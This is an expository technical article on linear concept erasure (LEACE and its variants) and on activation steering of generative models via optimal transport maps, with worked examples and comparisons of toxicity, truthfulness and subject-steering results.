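Erasing a concept at one layer may not keep it out of the rest of the network, because later layers can sometimes recompute it from other information. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted and applied an eraser at the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next layer, and repeated the process there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

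"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests the method by removing part-of-speech information from two families of language models. The erasers were fitted on about 4 million tokens of text and tested on another 4 million. Performance is measured in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. The control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random.

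| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that language models depend heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that SAL does more collateral damage than LEACE. The comparison supports the second claim well, since both methods remove all linear information about the same labels. The first claim is harder to judge because, after LEACE, three of the four Pythia models, including Pythia 12B, predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone seems unlikely to do this. The edits probably also removed information that correlates with part of speech, or produced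 activations unlike those the later layers received in training, and random directions are a weak control for either problem.

Scrubbing also revealed a practical problem with oblique projections, which can lengthen a vector. In the worked example, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0.8, 1)$. In early experiments, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. The researchers solved this by blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's, which never lengthens a vector. The blend still achieves guardedness because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

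LEACE's guarantee applies only to the distribution used to fit the eraser, so it does not automatically hold on new data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Further training can also undo it. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), the network that produces the representations keeps learning and can move private information into directions that a fixed eraser does not remove, so the researchers refit LEACE every five epochs (passes through the training data).

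### How much does it remove?

With $k$ groups, the $k$ differences $\mu_j - \mu$ add up to zero when weighted by group size, so at most $k - 1$ of them are independent. LEACE therefore removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For a two-valued concept it removes only one, but that dimension may also carry other information. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that LEACE does not promise to preserve an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the concept's. If the two directions have cosine similarity 0.8, for example, an orthogonal projection that deletes one shrinks the other to 60% of its length. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures such overlap by using LEACE to erase one concept and checking how much worse a probe then predicts another. Some variants of LEACE add a constraint to protect the task label.

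LEACE changes the representations as much to erase a weak concept as to erase a strong one. In the two-group formula, $\delta$ appears twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so its length cancels and only its direction matters. In the worked example, the mean squared change is 0.36 whether the group means are 1 apart or 0.01 apart. LEACE would remove a dimension even for a label assigned by coin flips, because the means of two finite samples are almost never exactly equal.

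This becomes serious when the concept is a vector of numbers. LEACE still applies, although guardedness then holds only for squared error, but the limit of $k - 1$ does not. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, wanted to know what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features that clinicians select. One approach is to erase the clinicians' features from the model's representation. In their constructed example, the representation and the concept each have four coordinates, and each coordinate of one is correlated with its counterpart in the other, two of them by only 0.3. The matrix of covariances between the two is then invertible, so the only $P$ that sends all of its columns to zero is the zero matrix, and LEACE maps every input to the same point. The researchers instead remove only directions whose correlation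 with the clinicians' features exceeds a threshold. This gives up linear guardedness but keeps information that the two sources barely share.

### Oracle LEACE and the mean shift

LEACE needs labels for fitting but not for use. If the label of each vector is known at use time as well, a smaller edit is possible. By the argument from the previous section, the cheapest way to move a group's mean to a chosen point is to add the same vector to every member. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1 - p$ and a common target mean $m$, the total cost is

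$$p\,\lVert m - \mu_1\rVert^2 + (1-p)\,\lVert m - \mu_0\rVert^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $m$ is the overall mean. The best edit therefore shifts each group to the overall mean:

$$x \mapsto x - (1-p)\,\delta \ \text{ in group 1}, \qquad x \mapsto x + p\,\delta \ \text{ in group 0}.$$

EleutherAI's blog post *Oracle LEACE* derives this as a special case of a more general rule, which is to predict the representation from the label by least squares and keep only the prediction errors plus the overall mean. With labels, the mean squared change to the representation does depend on how far apart the groups are. In the worked example, if the groups are equally large and their means are 1 apart, the change is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. If the means are 0.01 apart, it is almost zero. Similarly, in Tello Ayala and colleagues' example, the least-squares errors retain 91% of the variance of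 each weakly correlated factor, while LEACE retains none.

The drawback of Oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the representation. Suppose group A takes the values 0 and 2 equally often, while group B takes the value 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time. If the groups are equally large, the best classifier can identify the group from the value 62.5% of the time. Oracle LEACE moves both means to 1.25, so A's values become 0.25 and 2.25, and B's become −0.25 and 1.75. The groups now share no values, so a nonlinear probe can identify the group every time. EleutherAI observed this effect in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post recommends the method only for models that have finished training.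 Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because its output depends only on the input vector.

### Steering by projection

Some steering methods delete a component of a model's activations instead of adding a vector. If $s$ is the mean difference $\delta$ scaled to length one, the rule is $x \mapsto x - (s^\top x)\,s$. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this rule is LEACE for data with mean zero and identity covariance. Setting $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I$ in the two-group formula gives the same rule. On other data, the rule still makes the group means equal, since it sends $\delta$ to zero, but the edit is larger than necessary, as with the orthogonal projection in the worked example. The equivalence with LEACE does not apply to adding a fixed vector.

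People switch a concept to its opposite by subtracting twice the component, which reflects the vector. Gaintseva and colleagues show that doubling the LEACE correction gives the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the representation's covariance with the label. This edit, called LEACE-Switch, assumes that every input belongs either to the concept or to its opposite, and it switches in both directions. If the two groups are equally large, the edit swaps their means.

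To switch in one direction only, they introduced MidSteer. Let $C_s$ mark the inputs with the source concept and $C_t$ those with the target concept. MidSteer is the smallest affine edit $f$ for which

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(H),\, C_s) = \mathrm{Cov}(H,\, C_t).$$

If both concepts are equally common, the MidSteer edit moves the source group's mean to where the target group's mean was before the edit. For a single pair of concepts, the edit exists as long as the source concept has nonzero covariance with the representation. If the target label is constant, the right-hand side is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

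One experiment compared reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer at switching horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. All three turned requested horses into motorcycles about equally well. But when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, reflection and LEACE-Switch produced images closer to horses. Their score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer's stayed at 70.7.

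When used to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness. LEACE-Switch cut it to 0.346, and reflection did not reduce it. These results are for a strength of 5. MidSteer meets its covariance condition at a strength of 1, so the proof that its edit is the smallest possible does not apply at 5, the strength that worked best.

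## How does optimal transport match more than the mean?

Mean shifts, LEACE and MidSteer constrain only the group means. Optimal transport instead gives the source group the target group's whole distribution while moving the vectors as little as possible. For representations with hundreds of coordinates, this ideal edit is usually too hard to compute, so people use simpler maps that are exact only under some assumption about the groups.

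### Maps and couplings

In 1781, Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the lowest cost. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, restate the question for probability distributions. Let $X$ be a random draw from the source distribution $P$, and let $Q$ be the target distribution. With squared distance as the cost, Monge's problem is

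$$\min_{T:\; T_\sharp P = Q} \; \mathbb{E}\lVert T(X) - X\rVert^2 .$$

A transport map $T$ has to send all the mass at a point $x$ to the same place $T(x)$, so sometimes no map can turn one distribution into another. For example, no map can turn a group with four copies of −1 and four copies of 1 into a group with one −2, six zeros and one 2. The four copies of −1 all go to the same number, as do the four copies of 1, so the map can't produce exactly one −2.

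Leonid Kantorovich removed this obstacle in 1942 by letting the mass at a point split. Kantorovich's problem replaces the map with a coupling $\pi$, which is a joint distribution for a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. For finite groups, a coupling is a table with a row for each source vector and a column for each target vector. Each entry is the share of the total mass that goes from one to the other. The lowest possible cost is the squared Wasserstein distance:

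$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\lVert X - Y\rVert^2 .$$

In the example with eight numbers, the best coupling sends one of the −1s to −2 and the other three to 0. It also sends one of the 1s to 2 and the other three to 0. Every number moves by 1, so the squared distance is 1.

A coupling always exists, because pairing source and target vectors at random gives one. Kantorovich's version is also easier to solve than Monge's. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) explains that it is a linear program, which reliable algorithms can solve, whereas Monge's version is highly nonconvex. By Brenier's theorem, the two versions have the same solution if the source has a density and both distributions have finite variance. The best coupling is then a map that is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a map never reverses the order of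 two numbers.

If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the source and target means and $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_s$, the difference in means contributes $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the transport cost for every coupling and for every edit that equalises the means. A mean shift removes this contribution and leaves the rest of the cost unchanged. To get any closer to the target distribution, an edit has to change the group's spread or shape.

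### One coordinate: matching quantiles

Suppose that each representation is a single number. Take two source values $a_1 < a_2$ and two target values $b_1 < b_2$. Sending $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$ costs $2(a_2 - a_1)(b_2 - b_1)$ more than keeping them in order. The cheapest plan therefore sends the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. For continuous distributions, this becomes

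$$T(x) = Q_t(F_s(x)),$$

where $F_s(x)$ is the share of the source group at or below $x$, and $Q_t(u)$ is the value that has a share $u$ of the target group below it. An activation at the source's 90th percentile moves to the target's 90th percentile. The formula only requires that no single value make up a positive share of the source. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the same map is optimal for a large family of costs, of which squared distance is one.

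For example, let the source be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0, 1)$, and let the target be $N(3, 4)$, whose standard deviation is 2. A source value $x$ lies $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The target value at the same percentile lies $x$ target standard deviations above 3, so the map is

$$T(x) = 3 + 2x .$$

The average squared move is $\mathbb{E}[(3 + x)^2] = 9 + 1 = 10$. A mean shift adds 3 and produces $N(3, 1)$, which is still a squared distance of 1 from the target.

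Fitting a quantile map to each coordinate means storing two curves per coordinate. A modern generative model can have millions of activations, so Rodríguez and colleagues judged that storing all these curves could quickly become intractable.

### Gaussian groups: an affine map

Vectors with several coordinates have no natural order to preserve, and the optimal map usually has no formula. Gaussian groups are an exception. If their covariances are $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, the optimal map is affine:

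$$T(x) = \mu_t + A(x - \mu_s), \qquad A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

The squared distance also has a formula. Writing $\mathrm{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

$$W_2^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, and the squared distance is $(\mu_t - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma_s)^2$. In the previous example, $A = 2$ and the squared distance is $9 + 1 = 10$.

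The matrix $A$ is complicated because many matrices would produce the right covariance, and only one does so with the least movement. An affine edit with matrix $M$ turns $\Sigma_s$ into $M\Sigma_s M^\top$. To make this equal $\Sigma_t$, one can whiten the source, rotate it in any way at all, and then stretch it to the target's covariance. The average squared move is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma_s),$$

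so the best choice has the largest $\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma_s)$, which measures how closely the edited vector varies with the original. The maximum occurs when $M$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and $A$ is the only such matrix that gives the right covariance.

This argument uses means and covariances but does not require the groups to be Gaussian. Singh and colleagues derived the same map by finding the affine edit that gives the source group the target's mean and covariance with the smallest average squared change. They called it MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals). They assumed that both covariance matrices are invertible, which requires at least 769 examples per group when there are 768 coordinates.

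Their proof wrongly treats the problem as convex. In one dimension, a linear edit that takes a source with standard deviation 1 to a target with standard deviation 2 can have a slope of 2 or −2, but nothing in between. The result is still correct, and it also holds for nonlinear edits. For any edit that produces the right covariance, the trace of the covariance between the original and edited vectors is at most $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2})^{1/2}$, so no edit can match the means and covariances with a smaller mean squared change to the vectors.

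The affine map $T$ matches the target's mean and covariance, but $T(X)$ has the target's whole distribution only for some pairs of groups, such as two Gaussians or two groups that fill ellipsoids evenly. It does not for the two groups of eight numbers. Their means and variances already agree, so $A = 1$, the edit changes nothing, and the squared distance stays at 1.

The map can fail even when another affine map would match the groups perfectly. For example, if the source fills a square evenly and the target fills the same square turned by 45 degrees about its centre, a rotation would match them. But the two covariances are equal, so $A$ is the identity matrix and the edit leaves the source unchanged.

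The Gaussian map can change correlations, which maps for separate coordinates cannot. Suppose that both groups are Gaussian with two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between the coordinates is 0 in the source and 0.8 in the target. Each coordinate already has the right distribution, so coordinate-wise maps do nothing. The Gaussian map uses

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.894 & 0.447 \\ 0.447 & 0.894 \end{pmatrix}.$$

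The target has variance 1.8 along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ and 0.2 along $(1, -1)$. The map therefore scales the source by $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$ in the first direction and by $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ in the second. The squared distance is $(1.34 - 1)^2 + (0.45 - 1)^2 \approx 0.42$, and the coordinate-wise maps do not reduce it at all. The distance would be at least as large for non-Gaussian groups with the same covariances.

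### Linear-AcT: a line for each coordinate

Rodríguez and colleagues accepted this limitation when they designed Linear-AcT (linear activation transport), which edits every activation separately. To save memory and keep text generation fast, they also restricted each map to a straight line, $a \mapsto \omega a + \beta$. For a representation with 768 coordinates, these maps require 1,536 numbers in total, compared with 296,064 for the Gaussian map.

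To fit the lines, they run equally many source and target sentences through the model and average each activation over the words of a sentence. For each activation, this gives two lists of $n$ numbers. They sort both lists and pair the smallest with the smallest, which is the optimal coupling in one dimension. They then fit a line to the pairs by least squares. If $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the averages of the two lists, and $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ are the sorted values minus these averages, the line has

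$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^{\,2}}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a .$$

The online preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues contains an error that affects anyone implementing the method from it. Its formula for the slope has the target's sum of squares in the denominator, while the published version has the source's, as above. Setting the derivative of $\sum_i(\tilde b_{(i)} - \omega \tilde a_{(i)})^2$ to zero gives $\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)} = \omega \sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^{\,2}$, so the published version is right. For samples from $N(0, 1)$ and $N(3, 4)$, each $\tilde b_{(i)}$ is about twice $\tilde a_{(i)}$, so the correct slope is about 2. The preprint's formula gives about ½, which would narrow a group that needs widening.

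The slope also differs from the Gaussian one, as Rodríguez and colleagues point out. Least squares gives $\omega = r\,\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the distributions have the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch, $r$ is close to 1. Otherwise it is smaller, and the edited activations vary less than the target's. For the two groups of eight numbers, $r = 0.5$, so Linear-AcT turns −1 and 1 into −0.5 and 0.5. The edited group has a quarter of the target's variance, but its squared distance from the target is 0.75, compared with 1 before the edit. Linear-AcT therefore doesn't match the variance exactly, but it gets as close to the target distribution as an increasing line can.

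The table gives the squared distance that would remain after each edit with unlimited data.

| Edit | $N(0,1)$ to $N(3,4)$ | Correlation 0 to 0.8 | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Mean shift | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Linear-AcT | 0 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian map | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best coupling for each coordinate | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

Several older steering methods are also lines. Mean shifts have slope $\omega = 1$. Det-zero, a 2022 method, has $\omega = 0$ and sets selected activations to the target mean. AURA, from 2024, has $\beta = 0$ and $\omega < 1$, so it dampens neurons, with stronger dampening for those that better separate toxic from non-toxic sentences.

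Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, as in concept scrubbing with LEACE. They found that this steers more effectively than fitting every layer at once on the unedited model. *LinEAS* (2025) instead trains the maps for all layers together, with a loss that compares the groups' distributions at each layer. This takes longer than using a formula, but it can adjust an early map to account for its effects on later layers.

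A sample of a few hundred sentences contains few extreme activations, so the fitted line is least reliable there. A slope above 1 also pushes extreme values further out. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore edit only activations between the smallest and largest source values in the sample when removing a concept, but they edit every activation when adding one. Without the cut-off, each line can be merged into the model's next linear layer, so the edit adds no computation at run time.

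### Groups with clusters

An affine map applies the same matrix and constant everywhere, so it cannot give different shifts to clusters that need them. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduces CHaRS for groups with such clusters, modeling each group as a mixture of Gaussians with one Gaussian per cluster.

The Wasserstein distance between two such mixtures generally has no formula. The paper uses a substitute by Delon and Desolneux (2020), who allow only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. This restriction can make the lowest cost higher but never lower, and it reduces the problem to finding a small table of how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. The cost of moving one cluster to another is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, given by the formula above.

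In practice, CHaRS finds the clusters with k-means, which gives source centres $a_i$, target centres $b_j$ and the share of each group that falls in each cluster. Covariances estimated for each cluster would be noisy, so CHaRS assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances. The best map from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$ is then the shift $b_j - a_i$, with transport cost $C_{ij} = \lVert a_i - b_j\rVert^2$.

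The table $P$ of cluster matches minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij} .$$

The second sum is an entropy term, which favours tables that spread the mass over many entries. *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* (2017) credits Marco Cuturi with introducing this kind of regularisation in 2013 to make optimal transport faster to compute. The solution has the form $P_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$. It rescales the rows of the table to add up to the source shares, then rescales the columns to add up to the target shares. Rescaling the columns slightly changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the row and column sums are both correct.

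Because a source cluster can go to several target clusters, the table is still a coupling and not a map. CHaRS turns it into a map by barycentric projection, which sends each vector to the average of its destinations:

$$\hat T(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Y \mid X = x\,].$$

No other map is closer to the coupling in average squared distance, but averaging reduces the spread. In the example with eight numbers, the destinations of the −1s are −2, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of −0.5. The 1s go to 0.5, so the edited group has variance 0.25 instead of 1. (Linear-AcT gives the same answer here because a line can pass through any two points.)

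Suppose the source has equally large clusters centred at 0 and 10, and the target has equally large clusters centred at 6 and 10. The best match moves the first cluster by 6 and leaves the second in place. A mean shift adds 3 to both and misses both targets by 3. With regularisation strength $\varepsilon = 10$, Sinkhorn assigns 98% of each source cluster to the right target, and the average destinations are 6.07 and 9.93. With $\varepsilon = 40$, it assigns only 73% correctly, and the average destinations are 7.08 and 8.92. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, both average destinations approach 8, the mean of the whole target group, so too much regularisation merges clusters that should stay separate.

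A new vector may also lie between clusters, so CHaRS blends their shifts:

$$\hat T(x) = x + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)\,(b_j - a_i), \qquad w_{ij}(x) = \frac{P_{ij}\,k(x, a_i)}{\sum_{p,q} P_{pq}\,k(x, a_p)} .$$

The kernel $k(x, a) = \exp(-\lVert x - a\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ gives more weight to nearby centres, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a narrow kernel, a request near the malware cluster receives that cluster's shift. With a very wide kernel, every weight $w_{ij}$ becomes $P_{ij}$, and the sum becomes the mean difference $\delta$.

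CHaRS sets its kernel width from the median squared distance between $x$ and the cluster centres. If $\sigma^2$ equals this median, the kernel is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ for a centre at the median distance and at most 1 for the nearest centre. The nearest cluster then gets at most 1.65 times the weight of an equally large cluster at the median distance. With many clusters, this weighting changes the mean shift only slightly, much less than giving each vector the shift of its own cluster would.

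With $K$ clusters in each group, there are $K^2$ possible shifts, but they vary in at most $2K - 2$ directions. A second version of the method, CHaRS-PCT, keeps only the directions in which the shifts vary most. Both versions multiply the blended shift by a strength factor, as in ordinary steering. Neither is designed to match the covariances within clusters.

### Stopping partway

Partial steering, $(1 - \lambda)x + \lambda T(x)$, comes from Robert McCann's 1997 idea for building intermediate distributions between two others. For the map $3 + 2x$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the blend is $1.5 + 1.5x$. It turns $N(0, 1)$ into $N(1.5, 2.25)$, whose mean and standard deviation are both halfway to the target's. The squared Wasserstein distance from the source is 2.5, a quarter of the 10 between source and target, so the blend covers half the distance. With an optimal map, $\lambda$ is always the fraction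 of the distance covered. If two groups each move halfway towards the other, they meet at their barycentre, which some fairness methods use as a common target.

A non-optimal map that reaches the right distribution can behave very differently from the optimal one when it is only partly applied. For example, flipping every sign leaves the distribution $N(0, 1)$ unchanged, but halfway through the flip, at $\lambda = 0.5$, every value is zero and all information is lost.

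### Sample-to-sample transport and bridges

Khayatan and colleagues' method for steering robots, DiMaS, matches individual vectors instead of clusters. To control the speed of a robot arm, they take the representations with the lowest speeds as one group and those with the highest speeds as the other, leaving out the middle. They then couple the two samples with a version of Sinkhorn for large tables. A new vector moves to its nearest neighbour in the source sample and then to that neighbour's destination. They use a linear probe to restrict the edit to vectors that lack the desired feature.

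This makes no assumption about the shape of the groups, but two new vectors with the same nearest neighbour end up in the same place, so whatever distinguished them is lost. This may partly explain why Khayatan and colleagues found that full transport could make the robot fail at its task. They move each vector only part of the way, which preserves a share $1 - \lambda$ of the original.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use random paths in their method, COBRAS, which they present in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. In the four language models they studied, activations at a given layer had nearly the same length, with a standard deviation between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean. They therefore treat activations as points on a sphere, edit only the direction and restore the original length afterwards.

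They fit a Schrödinger bridge, which is a distribution over random paths that start in the undesired group and end in the desired one. Among all such distributions, it is the closest to Brownian motion, the path of a particle that moves at random. In practice, they only need to match the start and end points of the paths. This is an optimal transport problem with an entropy term, which the Sinkhorn algorithm solves.

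COBRAS edits a vector by moving it towards nearby desired samples and away from nearby undesired ones, using weights from the fitted bridge. The step is shorter for vectors that already point in the desired direction. A gate also weakens or turns off the edit for prompts unlike the samples, much as Linear-AcT leaves activations outside the observed range unchanged. The bridge matches the two distributions, but COBRAS uses it only to choose a direction and a gate, and sets the step length by separate rules. The edited vectors therefore need not follow the target distribution.

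## Does matching more than the mean steer generative models better?

To test whether matching more than the mean improves a model's output, researchers have to compare a mean shift and a transport map using the same layers, the same examples and equal tuning. Few comparisons meet all three conditions. Researchers often compare a new method with a mean shift applied at different layers or at a single untuned strength. If the new method does better, the reason may have little to do with matching more of the distribution.

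### Toxicity in GPT-2

Singh and colleagues met most of these conditions in 2024. They steered GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, away from toxic text with either a mean shift or MiMiC, the affine map that also matches covariances. Both edits used the same labelled comments, acted on the last hidden layer and followed the same rule for choosing which vectors to change. The model continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times each, and Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the continuations.

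In the table, the toxicity probability reflects how often a continuation scored above 0.5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so higher perplexity suggests less fluent text.

| Edit | Average of the highest toxicity score per prompt | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct words per word generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 0.58 |
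| Mean shift | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 0.58 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 0.54 |

MiMiC reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did, but it also made the text less fluent and slightly more repetitive. The mean shift lowered the toxicity probability by 0.09 and raised perplexity by 3.3, a reduction of about 0.027 per point of perplexity. MiMiC, which also matches the covariances, lowered the probability by another 0.07 and raised perplexity by another 2.7, or about 0.026 per point, so the trade-off was almost the same for both steps. The mean shift in this comparison had a strength of 1. A stronger shift might have reached MiMiC's toxicity at a similar perplexity, or it might have damaged the text more. Without that test, we can't tell whether MiMiC is a better edit or only a stronger one.

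Methods that need fine-tuning or extra gradient computations can do better on both measures. One of them, DExperts, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 at a perplexity of 27.15.

### Toxicity in Gemma and Llama

Rodríguez and colleagues ran the closest like-for-like test. They compared Linear-AcT, which fits a line for each activation, with Mean-AcT, which is the same except that it fixes the slope of every line at 1.

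The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a classifier labelled the continuations. They tried each method on several kinds of layer and at a range of strengths. For each method, they reported the setting with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by less than one point.

On Gemma2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. On Llama3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with Mean-AcT and 1.35% with Linear-AcT. There is no sign on either model that matching the variance, as Linear-AcT does, reduced toxicity further.

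The side effects on Gemma were mixed. Linear-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for Mean-AcT, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for Mean-AcT. But Linear-AcT produced more varied text than Mean-AcT, scoring 0.134 rather than 0.140 on a measure of how much generated sentences repeat one another. The unedited model scored 0.130.

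### What made the newer mean shift better?

Mean-AcT worked far better than Activation Addition, the older method that takes its vector from a single pair of prompts. Activation Addition only reduced Gemma's toxicity to 3.96%. Both methods only shift the mean, so the improvement must come from other choices.

One candidate is fitting the layers in order. To test this separately from the slope, Rodríguez and colleagues also fitted all the layers at once on the unedited model. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

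| Model and edited layers | Mean-AcT, all at once | Mean-AcT, in order | Linear-AcT, all at once | Linear-AcT, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.35 |

Fitting in order helped in all six comparisons, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point each time. Adding the slope helped on the attention layers and slightly hurt on the normalisation layers. Nearly all of these differences were smaller than the run-to-run variation. When Llama3-8B-instruct judged the same continuations, fitting in order reduced toxicity in five of six comparisons, while adding the slope did so in only three.

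The choice of word positions made a much bigger difference. When Rodríguez and colleagues fitted Linear-AcT to the last word of each sentence instead of the average over all words, toxicity fell from 0.70% to 0.47%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 51.9% to 48.5%. Using each activation's maximum over the sentence gave 1.80% toxicity and 47.0% accuracy, both worse than the other two choices. An unfair choice of positions could therefore easily hide a real advantage of one map over another or create a false one.

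A well-tuned shift was also competitive. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), in the version that shifts activations along a classifier's weights, cut Gemma's toxicity to 0.74% when applied to the attention layers. On the same layers, Mean-AcT reached 1.06% and Linear-AcT 0.90%. However, ITI needed a strength of 8 and raised perplexity by 0.92, several times the increase from either of the other two methods.

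### Truthfulness and chosen subjects

Variance matching helped slightly with truthfulness. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest likelihood. Gemma2-2B chose correctly on 21.1% of questions without an edit, 25.1% with Mean-AcT and 26.0% with Linear-AcT. The gap between the two edits is about three times the variation between runs, so it is probably real. On Llama3-8B, the corresponding scores were 25.5%, 32.9% and 33.2%, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Shifting the mean alone produced about four fifths of Linear-AcT's gain on Gemma and nearly all of it on Llama.

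These scores come from editing all the normalisation layers, which worked best for both versions. When Rodríguez and colleagues edited only Gemma's attention layers, Linear-AcT scored 21.7% and Mean-AcT 21.6%. Editing the normalisation layers instead therefore improved Linear-AcT's score by over four points, compared with about one point from adding the slope.

The two versions differed more when the goal was to make Gemma write about a chosen subject. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength near 1, and Mean-AcT at about 2.5. For each of seven subjects, Rodríguez and colleagues collected 700 sentences about it and 700 about other things, then generated 500 sentences at each strength. At Linear-AcT's best strength, the median subject appeared in 87% of the sentences. Above that strength, subjects appeared less often and the text quickly got worse.

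At a strength of about 5, ITI came close to Linear-AcT in both subject frequency and perplexity. So a shift can produce a similar result, at least along a classifier's direction and at other layers, but someone has to find the right strength for each new task. ITI's best strength on Gemma was 8 for toxicity, 5 for subjects and 2 for truthfulness, and on Llama it was 3 for toxicity. Some ITI settings more than halved MMLU accuracy. Linear-AcT's best results all came at or near a strength of 1.

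This is a practical argument for matching the variance, but the evidence for it is limited because Mean-AcT also gave its best results at a strength of 1 for toxicity and truthfulness. That predictability may come from fitting the layers in order and averaging over words, which can also be done with a mean shift.

### Training all the layers together

In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested LinEAS, which trains the lines for all layers together, on four language models. They trained it on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on the harder of their two prompt sets, which has 2,546 prompts.

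| Model | No edit | Mean shift, middle layer | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 23.3 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 22.3 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 |

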